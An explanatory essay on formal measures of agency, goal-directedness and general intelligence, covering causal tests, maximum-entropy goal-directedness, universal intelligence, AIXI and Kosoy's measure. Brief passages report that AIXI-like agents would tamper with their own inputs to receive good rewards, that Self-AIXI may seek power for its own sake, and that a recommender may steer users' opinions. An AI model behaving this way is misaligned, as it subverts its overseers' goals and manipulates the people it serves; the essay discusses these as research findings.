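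*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) reuses three of Dennett's examples. Somebody who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain its parabolic path, which Newton's laws predict more easily. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The most useful example here is a game-playing computer. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, contains a network that can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. The network therefore qualifies for the intentional stance, although it would fail a definition that requires internal search.

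Demski calls a related idea *Vingean agency*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A system has Vingean agency relative to an observer if the observer can predict its results better than its actions. Suppose a spectator gives each of Deep Blue's 40 moves a probability of 1/5 and its victory a probability of 99%. The moves surprise the spectator by about 93 bits in total, and the victory by about 0.01 bits.

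Being able to predict an outcome but not the steps that lead to it isn't enough to infer a goal. We can predict that a drop of ink will colour a glass of water evenly, even though we can't follow its molecules. Yudkowsky's second condition excludes this case because physics explains the even colour without a goal. Vingean agency also depends on the observer, so Deep Blue wouldn't have it for an observer who could work out all its moves in advance.

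### Agents against devices

Orseau and his co-authors turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if the observer describes it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if the observer describes it by the goal it pursues. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer considers the two equally likely. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / ( P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) )

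Each probability on the right is a weighted average, over many possible goals for the agent model and over many possible rules for the other model. In the agent model, the system takes one of the best actions for its goal with some fixed probability and otherwise makes a mistake. The average for this model also covers all values of that probability.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. Orseau and colleagues report the probabilities as natural logarithms. Converted into bits, they are the lengths of the messages needed to record each path:

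| Path of the triangle | Recorded as a device | Recorded as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 26 bits | 54 bits |
| Along the walls | 29 bits | 66 bits |
| Straight to a balloon | 26 bits | 16 bits |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 bits | 104 bits |
| Towards one balloon, then to another (agent may change goals) | 93 bits | 44 bits |
| The same path (agent may not change goals) | 93 bits | 133 bits |
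| At random for 100 steps | 204 bits | 208 bits |

Each bit of difference doubles the odds, so the straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The slow path favours an agent even more strongly, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there.

The table also shows two limitations of the method. The triangle that changes goals counts as an agent only if the observer has allowed for such changes. The method also classifies the random triangle as a device with 92% probability, although giving each of the four directions an equal chance would describe its path in only 200 bits. Neither the agent nor the device description explains the random triangle's movement, but the formula divides all the probability between them.

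The evidence for an agent is limited when the observer considers every possible device. In the ideal version of the test, a device whose program is ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ˡ. A planner is itself a program, so a planner with a goal attached is also a device, and describing an agent this way adds at most the length of the planner. The evidence for an agent can therefore never exceed that number of bits, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time, which lowers the weight of devices that plan. Agents receive no penalty for planning, so everything may then look like an agent, and the proposed correction is to count the length of each goal twice. The observer chooses that factor of two, and another factor would move the line between agents and devices.

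### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to tests of agency based on compression. Such a test considers only actual behaviour, so it could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock stops water perfectly because it happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Compression also can't work when there is hardly anything to compress, as with a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice.

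One definition of an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably set a different price. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, a mouse that has had enough trials to learn this will switch to choosing left. It will also switch if the ice changes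 so that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. If both change, it should choose right again.

Further experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from what is only a means to it. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind correctly identifies all the agents in a system and their goals. The proof assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change, that only agents adapt in this way, and that the experimenter can impose any relationship between the variables. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the procedure works for agents that respond imperfectly.

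By this test, a thermostat isn't an agent, even though it corrects its own errors. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known that the heater would do this. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat *together with its design process* as an agent. They treat most AI systems trained by trial and error in the same way, because the training process adapts but the frozen policy generally doesn't. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Failing the test therefore doesn't mean that a frozen system is harmless.

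A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* asked whether gradient descent, the step-by-step method that the square root program used, would also be an agent under this definition. The reply was that it might, but that this would be far from the ordinary meaning of "agent".

The causal test can change a practical conclusion about safety. A system that recommends content may learn to push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than for real ones. The system then seems, in a diagram of its incentives, to have no reason to change anyone's opinions. But engineers often build such a model from records of past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, those records would be different, which would change the model and therefore the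 system's policy. So by the causal test, the system may still be steering its users' opinions.

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the causal test, later criticised it. The test requires somebody to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, and the mouse counts as an agent only with these labels. The test also gives only a yes-or-no answer.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

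Their alternative asks how well a goal predicts behaviour, compared with random guessing. To make a prediction from a goal, they need a model of how somebody with that goal would act, and they don't want to assume that the somebody is competent. So for each level of success they take the most random policy that achieves it, which adds as few assumptions as possible. For a single decision, the model chooses action a in situation s with probability

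π_β(a | s) = e^(βu(a,s)) / Σ e^(βu(a′,s))

Here u(a,s) is the expected utility of the action, the sum runs over all the available actions, and β is the level of competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the model almost always picks the best action. With n available actions, the *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of the actual behaviour is

MEG = the maximum over β of E[ log₂ π_β(a | s) − log₂(1/n) ]

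where E averages over what the system really does. When there are several decisions, their terms add up.

Take another mouse, this time without ice, that can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and runs towards it 80% of the time. Let the cheese be worth 1 and its absence −1. The model fits best at β = ln 2, when it runs towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The score is then

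0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.28 bits

A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that ignored it would score 0.

Shifting or rescaling the utilities leaves the score unchanged, because β adjusts to compensate. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. But a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits too, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident, and mention that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

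If the observer doesn't know the goal, the measure takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. This could bring back the problem of the thirty coin flips, since any fixed behaviour gets the maximum score for the goal of behaving in exactly that way. The observer avoids this by limiting which variables a goal may refer to, rather than by appealing to simplicity. A goal may refer to where the cheese ends up, for example, but not to the system's own actions.

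The experiments used a small grid in which a policy must get from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff while a wind blows towards the cliff. Scores use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. An optimal policy scored 37.8 for the official goal. When the goal area grew from one square to two, three and four, the score fell to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. A larger target is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the policy was trying to. When the method instead searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it was aiming only at those.

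In another experiment, policies mixed good moves with random ones. With 10% random moves, the score was only 2.4 for the official goal but 26.1 for the best-fitting one, and with 90% both were close to zero. A score of 2.4 is very low for a policy that usually moves well. The likely reason is that random moves beside a cliff lose a lot of reward, and the measure compares the policy with a model that earns the same reward, so a mostly competent policy is compared with a much more erratic one. The search for the best-fitting goal is also unreliable. In the one-square case, it found a goal that scored 34.3, below the official goal's 37.8, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search gives only a lower limit on the best-fitting goal's score.

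A score also applies only to the situations in which it was measured. The agent trained in mazes with only red doors, for example, would get the same score in those mazes for reaching doors as for reaching red things. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining their measure with experimental changes like those Kenton and colleagues use, which might distinguish the real goal from one that just happened to fit the behaviour.

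### Language models

The choice of variables matters a great deal for language models. If the variable is the output text, a model that always gives the same answer to the same question would get the maximum score for the goal of producing that text, which is uninformative. The observer has to choose a variable beyond the text, such as whether a user's opinion shifts or whether a program works, and may easily overlook the one that matters.

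In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt, who worked on both the causal and the maximum-entropy tests, and his colleagues instead gave each model an explicit goal and measured how fully it used its abilities to pursue it. They estimated those abilities from separate subtasks, then compared the model's performance on the whole task with what the subtask results implied. For instance, if those results imply a 90% success rate but the model succeeds only 60% of the time, it is not fully using its abilities to pursue the goal. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. The method avoids the problem of inferring a goal by supplying one, so it can't detect a goal that nobody gave the model.

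*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) instead adopts the causal definition for systems in which AI agents interact with people and one another. It notes that the AI community's conditions for agency are much looser than those for human agency. Under the causal definition, an observer can ask whether such a system adapts when the consequences of its actions change, and doesn't have to decide whether the system has experiences.

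### Preferences and mistakes

People sometimes fail to get what they want, so an observer inferring their goals has to separate the goals from the mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour doesn't do this.

They describe a person as a pair of a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and forgetfulness. Even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation can't recover the pair, because any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough.

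Suppose the gardener opens the vents by hand on warm evenings but forgets whenever she has visitors. At least four explanations fit everything she does:

- She wants healthy plants, and visitors distract her.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, including leaving the vents shut when she has visitors, and she does it perfectly.
- She wants nothing, and simply follows this routine.
- She wants the plants to die, and she is as bad at killing them as the first gardener is good at keeping them alive.

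A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the perfect gardener or the one who wants nothing. Every explanation has to produce her actual policy, so none can be much simpler than a description of that policy. Given that description, a line or two of code turns it into either of these explanations. The explanation that makes her murderous is the sensible one with two minus signs added, one in front of the reward and one in the planner, so it is about as simple.

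Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the trivial ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of what those people wanted has to include the size of each bias. This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the failure of many attempts to find a simple method. The result also depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

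The explanations predict the gardener's behaviour equally well but have very different consequences for an AI that is supposed to serve her. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about one another's motives must share *normative assumptions* that they didn't get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

The formal tests make such assumptions too. Orseau and colleagues assume an agent that mostly takes the best action, and MacDermott and colleagues assume one whose mistakes are as random as possible. The mouse that runs away from the cheese is a simpler example of the same problem as the murderous gardener. It might dislike cheese, or it might want cheese and be systematically bad at getting it. Both explanations give the same score of 0.28 bits and the same prediction of what the mouse will do next.

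### Whose psychology

These tests reveal little about a system's inner life, and their results depend heavily on the observer, who supplies the list of possible goals, the penalty assigned to each description, the variables and the boundary of the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency is Frame-Dependent* that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices. They consider four properties commonly required of an agent: it has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts. They argue that a system has each of these properties only relative to a frame of reference.

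As in the thermostat example, where including the designers within the system's boundary makes it an agent, whether a system adapts depends on how we describe it. Suppose a controller takes yesterday's weather into account. The same wiring follows a fixed rule if we define the rule over the whole history of readings, but a new rule every day if we define it over only that day's reading.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. That is too strong if it means that every attribution of goals is equally justified. Once an observer has fixed the goals, the rules and the prior, the triangle's straight path favours the hypothesis that it is an agent by 940 to 1, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The observer needn't be human. Orseau and colleagues envisage a mechanical one and call their definition "mostly non-anthropocentric",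 which seems fair. Human expectations can still enter through the list of possible goals, as they did when somebody included reaching a balloon but not reaching a corner.

When used for prediction, the tests rely on the abilities of an observer instead of the psychology of the system. The observer could be a program with a stated prior and a stated amount of computing time. Deciding what somebody *really* wants still depends on human psychology, because the normative assumptions come from people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any particular account of a person's desires and mistakes contains information about the culture and personality of whoever wrote it.

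The causal test depends least on the observer's skill at prediction. An observer who could calculate the movement of every molecule in the mouse would not predict its behaviour any better by supposing that it wants cheese. But if the observer moved the cheese to the other side and gave the mouse time to learn, the mouse would still change direction.

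## Measuring capability across many goals and environments

An observer who knows a system's goal, and how strongly the system pursues it, still doesn't know what the system could do with another goal or in other surroundings. Suppose safes have six-digit combinations. A device that always dials the same number opens one safe in a million, while a locksmith's tool opens any of them. On the safe that the device opens, both score about 20 bits of optimisation power. They differ only on the other safes, where the device scores zero.

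Adding up the bits from many tasks is not a good way to measure general capability, because the total would depend mostly on which tasks have many possible outcomes. Printing 0 on the twenty-digit printer would add 66 bits, while perfect control of the three greenhouse vents would add only 3. A measure of general capability needs a common scale of success and a rule for choosing and weighting the tasks.

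### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed such a measure, having condensed their collection of definitions into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The universal intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over environments μ. At each step the policy sends an action to the environment, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the *reward*. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ.

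Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, which puts every task on a scale from 0 to 1. The more common method multiplies each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. But with a factor of 0.95, rewards more than about 20 steps ahead matter little, and whatever horizon one chooses, some task needs a longer one.

The measure includes every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments can involve chance, since a computer can calculate the probabilities of coin tosses without being able to predict the outcomes. The measure excludes environments that no finite program describes, because nobody could use a computer to test a policy in them.

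K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program is written for a chosen *reference machine*, a computer that can run any program. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, so some have to count more than others. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor. Somebody who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. With these weights, a policy that bets on simple explanations does well on average, but it can still fail in a particular case. In one of their examples, a man points to $10 notes one at a time, asks "Yes or no?" and hands over the note whenever the player says yes. After twelve rounds a sensible player says yes again,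 and the man shoots him. A less intelligent player might have missed the pattern, said no and lived.

The weights reflect how hard an environment is to describe, which can differ from how hard it is to do well there. For example, an environment might take a very long program to describe and still give the full reward whatever the policy does.

### A version with three environments

Suppose a controller opens or shuts a single vent each night. If the setting on night k is right, the controller receives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ in the morning, so a perfect record earns ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. There are three greenhouses. Opening the vent is always right in greenhouse A, and shutting it is always right in greenhouse B. In greenhouse C, the right settings are open, shut, shut, open, repeating every four nights. Let the shortest programs for A and B each be 3 bits long, and let the shortest program for C be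 7 bits.

One policy, the learner, opens the vent on the first night. From then on, it keeps the same setting after a night with a reward and switches after a night without one. Another policy, the specialist, follows C's four-night pattern whatever happens.

| Greenhouse | Weight | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 1/128 | 0.67 | 1 |
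| Weighted sum | | 0.193 | 0.133 |

The learner scores higher, although the specialist performs perfectly in the greenhouse it was built for. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that records which rewards followed which actions and usually repeats the best action. Chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments.

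### AIXI

*AIXI*, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible universal intelligence. He and Legg derived their measure from it. AIXI starts by giving every environment its weight of 2^(−K(μ)), then lowers the weights of environments that predicted the observations badly. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes this rule as a long chain that alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over the environment's possible responses.

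If the three greenhouses were the only environments, the same procedure would open the vent on the first night. If no reward came, the greenhouse would have to be B. If a reward came, A would be sixteen times as likely as C, so it would open the vent again and switch to C's pattern only if the second night brought no reward. It would earn 1 in A, ½ in B and ¾ in C, for a score of 0.1934 against the learner's 0.1927. The specialist would still beat it in C. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI likewise does not earn the most in every environment, though no other agent has a higher weighted average.

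### Tests based on complexity

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to defining a random sequence as one with no regularity at all. A statistician can test for only some regularities, but defining randomness as passing those tests would be worse, since somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passes them.

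In the 1990s, José Hernández-Orallo had already based a usable test on algorithmic complexity. His *C-Test* asks people or machines to continue sequences such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because the sequence alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. This question has a complexity of 12, while a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9. The test's measure of complexity also counts running time, which makes it possible to calculate. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that nothing the test-taker does changes what comes next, so the test can't measure how well the test-taker explores.

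Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, found a way to test policies that act. They generated environments by choosing the bits of a program at random. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ, so simple environments get extra weight without anyone calculating K. The programs were in an extended version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for too long, and reversed the rewards in half of the trials so that random behaviour would score zero on average.

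Most of the agents were tested on 10,000 programs each. In runs of 100,000 steps, the random agent scored lowest. An agent that only tracked the average reward of each action scored higher, followed by three versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning which actions bring reward in which situations. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest. It lost this lead in shorter runs, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Giving it more search at each step consistently raised its score.

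Legg and Veness expected this order. The match is reassuring but weak evidence, since they had no independent measure of the agents' intelligence to compare it with. The experiment does show that one can estimate something close to Υ for real programs.

### How much the reference machine matters

Switching to another reference machine changes the length of a shortest program by at most a constant, the number of bits needed to make one machine imitate the other. This is fairly harmless for sequence prediction, where it adds only a limited number of errors, but it can be much worse for universal intelligence. Suppose a new machine has a built-in instruction for greenhouse C's pattern, so that C takes 2 bits to describe instead of 7 and its weight rises to 1/4. The specialist now scores 0.375 and the learner 0.354, which reverses their ranking even though neither has changed.

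Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large it can be. Their results concern *universal mixtures*, which are weighted averages of all the environments in which every environment has some positive weight. Each reference machine yields one. For any universal mixture ξ and any ε greater than zero, however small:

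- *Theorem 7.* For any computable policy π, there is a universal mixture ξ′ with the following property. After any history consistent with π at which ξ gives π an expected reward above ε, the action π takes is the only optimal one under ξ′.
- *Corollary 13.* There is a universal mixture ξ′ such that AIXI built with ξ′ scores within ε of the lowest possible score when ξ supplies the weights.
- *Corollary 14.* For any version of AIXI built with ξ, there is a universal mixture ξ′ under which that agent scores at most ε, while the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.
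- *Corollary 15.* For any computable policy, there is a universal mixture ξ′ under which the policy scores within ε of the highest possible score.

There is a reference machine on which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. Two further theorems rule out other ways of singling out AIXI. If rewards count only for a fixed number of steps, some universal mixture makes every policy optimal (Theorem 6). In any class that includes all these environments, every policy is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere (Theorem 18).

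In the proof of Theorem 7, Leike and Hutter add a trap, an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π and gives no reward after the agent departs from it. They give this environment most of the weight, so with ε = 0.1 it has a probability of about 0.91 as long as the agent has followed π. An agent that departs from π can therefore expect at most 0.09 in future reward, while one that stays can expect more than 0.1. An agent that keeps following π never finds out whether the trap is real, because it would see the same thing either way. If π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same, although random guessing would get half the bits right.

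One reply is that such machines are unnatural. Legg and Veness got similar results when they varied the size of their machine's alphabet and the order of its outputs, but these were small changes to the only machine they tried. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require that a machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The requirement is also weaker than it looks. When ε is one in a thousand, the machine with the trap needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The ordinary machine needs more bits to imitate the one with the trap when π is more complex, so a simple dogma such as "do nothing" is harder to exclude than an elaborate one.

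Another reply is to make the agent explore more, for example by having it act for a while as if a randomly chosen hypothesis were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that this can alleviate AIXI's failure to learn to act optimally. But exploration changes the agent, not the measure, so by Corollary 15 one can still choose a machine on which almost any policy looks highly intelligent.

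*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor altogether. This objection seems right if the aim is to predict how a system will do in hospitals or markets, because how often such environments occur needn't depend on how short their programs are. Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex reference machine could resemble the real world, giving likely situations more weight. The score would then be more useful, but it would depend on somebody's description of the world.

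### Goals other than reward

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment gives the agent its rewards. They concede that the real universe doesn't do this, and that it would be more accurate to have a separate goal system reward the agent based on the state of the world. They made the goal part of the environment for simplicity.

Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) describes a problem with agents like AIXI, which can optimise only the signals they receive, not parts of the world they can't observe. Given the chance, such an agent would tamper with its own input to receive good signals instead of making good things happen.

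A system that skilfully pursues a goal other than reward may earn little reward and score badly, which is a problem for the measure. The lowest possible score belongs to a version of AIXI that minimises reward, and Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a symmetric choice of weights under which random behaviour scores ½. On that scale, a score near ½ could belong to a system that can't do anything or to one that is very good at something the rewards don't depend on.

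Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the reward in AIXI with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. For some utility functions, no policy is optimal. For example, suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. The agent should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to the utility. They prove that an optimal policy then exists.

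Another difficulty is that some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing observations, and no method can exclude them all. One interpretation is that the agent has died. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives 2, but each time it has an even chance of killing the agent first, which ends all rewards. Rewards at step t are multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ, so the expected total is 1 for always choosing the safe action and 2/3 for always choosing the risky one.

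The alternative is to treat the missing predictions as ignorance about what happens next, and to assume the worst. If every step must give a reward of at least 1, the worst case after a missing prediction is a reward of 1 per step, and the risky policy has a value of 4/3. The two interpretations therefore lead to opposite actions. The pessimistic one makes the value easier to approximate by computer, but Wyeth and Hutter grant that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth adds that he doesn't expect it to be easy to write a utility function that is both safe and useful.

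Hayashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, considers empowerment as an intrinsic drive. *Empowerment* is the mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow, so it is high when the agent has a lot of control over what happens. Hayashi interprets one term in the formula for Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions, as a form of empowerment. He concludes that such an agent would seek power for its own sake as well as to secure later rewards. This interpretation covers one idealised design, so it is limited evidence about how other capable systems would behave.

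### An agent outside its world

The agent in Legg and Hutter's formula only exchanges symbols with its environment. A robot's arms are part of the environment, but the policy that controls them is outside the environment. The policy's calculations take no time, and nothing in the environment can damage or rewrite the policy. Universal intelligence therefore can't measure how well a system protects its own hardware.

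Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, discuss an earlier proposal by Stuart Russell that partly corrects this by considering only policies that a given machine can run. The machine has a fixed time to choose each action, say a hundredth of a second, and a default action follows if it doesn't choose in time.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the world it predicts. AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers, so its own behaviour isn't among its hypotheses. This makes it hard to guarantee that such an agent will learn to predict itself.

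### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on AI alignment, proposed a measure that returns to Yudkowsky's idea of counting how many alternatives would have done at least as well. He counted outcomes, and in one variant plans. She counts policies, and weights them by simplicity. For a utility function U and a probability distribution over environments, the score of a policy π is

g(π) = −log₂( share of policies π′ with E[U | π′] ≥ E[U | π] )

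The share is the probability that a randomly generated program is a policy with at least as high an expected utility.

This example reuses the three greenhouses, with their weights as the distribution and total reward as the utility. The table adds three more policies and lists an assumed program length for each. The remaining random programs crash and receive no reward.

| Policy | Program length | Weighted reward | Share at least as good | Score |
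|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI's procedure for three greenhouses | 8 bits | 0.1934 | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| Learner | 4 bits | 0.1927 | 17/256 | 3.91 bits |
| Learner that shuts the vent on the first night | 4 bits | 0.1888 | 33/256 | 2.96 bits |
| Specialist | 6 bits | 0.1328 | 37/256 | 2.79 bits |
| Always open | 3 bits | 0.1297 | 69/256 | 1.89 bits |
| Always shut | 3 bits | 0.1281 | 101/256 | 1.34 bits |

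Kosoy's measure counts policies instead of outcomes, which answers several objections to Yudkowsky's score. A machine that prints 0 gets only a few bits however many digits its printer has, because the program "print 0" is short. Printing ten million identical bits also gets only a few bits, whereas it got almost ten million under Yudkowsky's score. Pressing a button that brings about the best possible world takes only a short program too, so it gets little more than pressing a button that produces a taco. Luck no longer counts, because the score depends on expected utility rather than the actual outcome. For the same reason, Kosoy's measure never ranks a worse gamble above a better one, whereas the average score in bits did so with the gardener's two methods.

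The utility function can describe any goal, so the measure also applies to systems that don't pursue rewards. A greenhouse controller with crossed wires can score highly if the utility function favours ruined plants. Whether a score reflects general capability depends on the distribution over environments. If the distribution contains only one safe, a device that always dials that safe's combination can score about 20 bits. If all combinations are equally likely, dialling a fixed number is hardly better than doing nothing, and only a method that works on many safes scores well.

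Kosoy's measure is also less sensitive to the reference machine than Legg and Hutter's. If two machines can simulate each other with c extra bits, using one instead of the other to generate policies changes any score by at most c bits. The switch can't reverse a ranking, because a policy with a higher expected utility never has a lower score. Both results require the distribution over environments to stay the same. If that distribution also comes from a reference machine, switching to a machine that gives greenhouse C a shorter program will again put the specialist ahead of the learner.

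As Armstrong complained, a result can still be very hard to find and only slightly better. AIXI's procedure has twice the learner's score but earns less than half a percent more reward.

When the goal is unknown, Kosoy proposes searching for the utility function and distribution that give the policy the highest score after subtracting the bits needed to describe them. The goal of behaving exactly as the system does then has a net score of about zero, because describing it takes about as many bits as describing the policy. The explanation that the gardener wants to kill her plants and is very bad at it also fails, because almost any policy would kill them at least as well. This method assumes that a system is good at getting what it wants, which is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer has to add.

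The measure has an upper limit if it ignores computing time, because a program that tries every possible policy and keeps the best one is short, even though it may take extremely long to run. For example, a program that plays perfect chess needs only the rules and an exhaustive search, so even the strongest chess player can't score more bits than that program's length. Kosoy's first solution was to count running time as part of a policy's complexity. She later noted that the limit also disappears if no computer can calculate the distribution over environments, as with AIXI's, because then no program matches the best policy.

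## Counting resources, and measuring against people

Yudkowsky's score ignores how long a system took to reach its outcome, so the exhaustive search that led Kosoy to count running time is a problem here too. A reader of Armstrong's first critique objected that such a search would get the highest possible score on every problem. The reply was that real systems have deadlines, so an AI that somebody will smash in a year scores nothing if its search takes a century. The reader accepted this, but pointed out that the same program then gets different scores for ten minutes' work and ten years' work, so somebody has to state the time limit.

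### Dividing by the cost

Yudkowsky accounts for resource use at the end of *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The cross-domain requirement excludes bees and beavers, since bees build hives and beavers build dams but neither builds both. The efficiency requirement excludes natural selection, which works in many domains but needs a vast number of real trials.

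Yudkowsky first suggested dividing the bits of optimisation by the resources used. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he conceded that this was very naive. Suppose one system draws a single outcome at random, and another draws 1,024 and keeps the best. The first averages 1.44 bits, and the second averages 10.8 bits, or 0.011 per draw. By this measure, the first system is about 136 times as intelligent as the second, although both search at random.

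Subtracting a penalty works better here. If the penalty is one bit for each doubling of the number of draws, the two systems score 1.44 and 0.83 bits, and no blind search averages more than 1.44. Muehlhauser (2012) similarly proposed measuring optimisation power over a standard set of environments and penalising the use of resources, for instance with the *speed prior*, which roughly halves a program's weight whenever its running time doubles.

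Yudkowsky's example was a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Dividing bits by operations rates them equally, but he suspected that the second was better designed. The subtraction rule also ranks the second higher. If testing one outcome takes one operation, a trillion blind guesses would find about 40 bits, so the first mind does no better than blind guessing, while the second does about 39 bits better.

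In the end he thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. By this test human engineers rank far above natural selection, because with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments they would produce much better designs than biology has. Some pairs can't be ranked. Suppose one greenhouse controller achieves 10 bits with an hour of computing and 12 with four hours, while another achieves 6 and 16. Neither ranks above the other, because the first does better with one hour and the second with four. One commenter suggested treating the ability to use extra resources as a separate dimension of intelligence.

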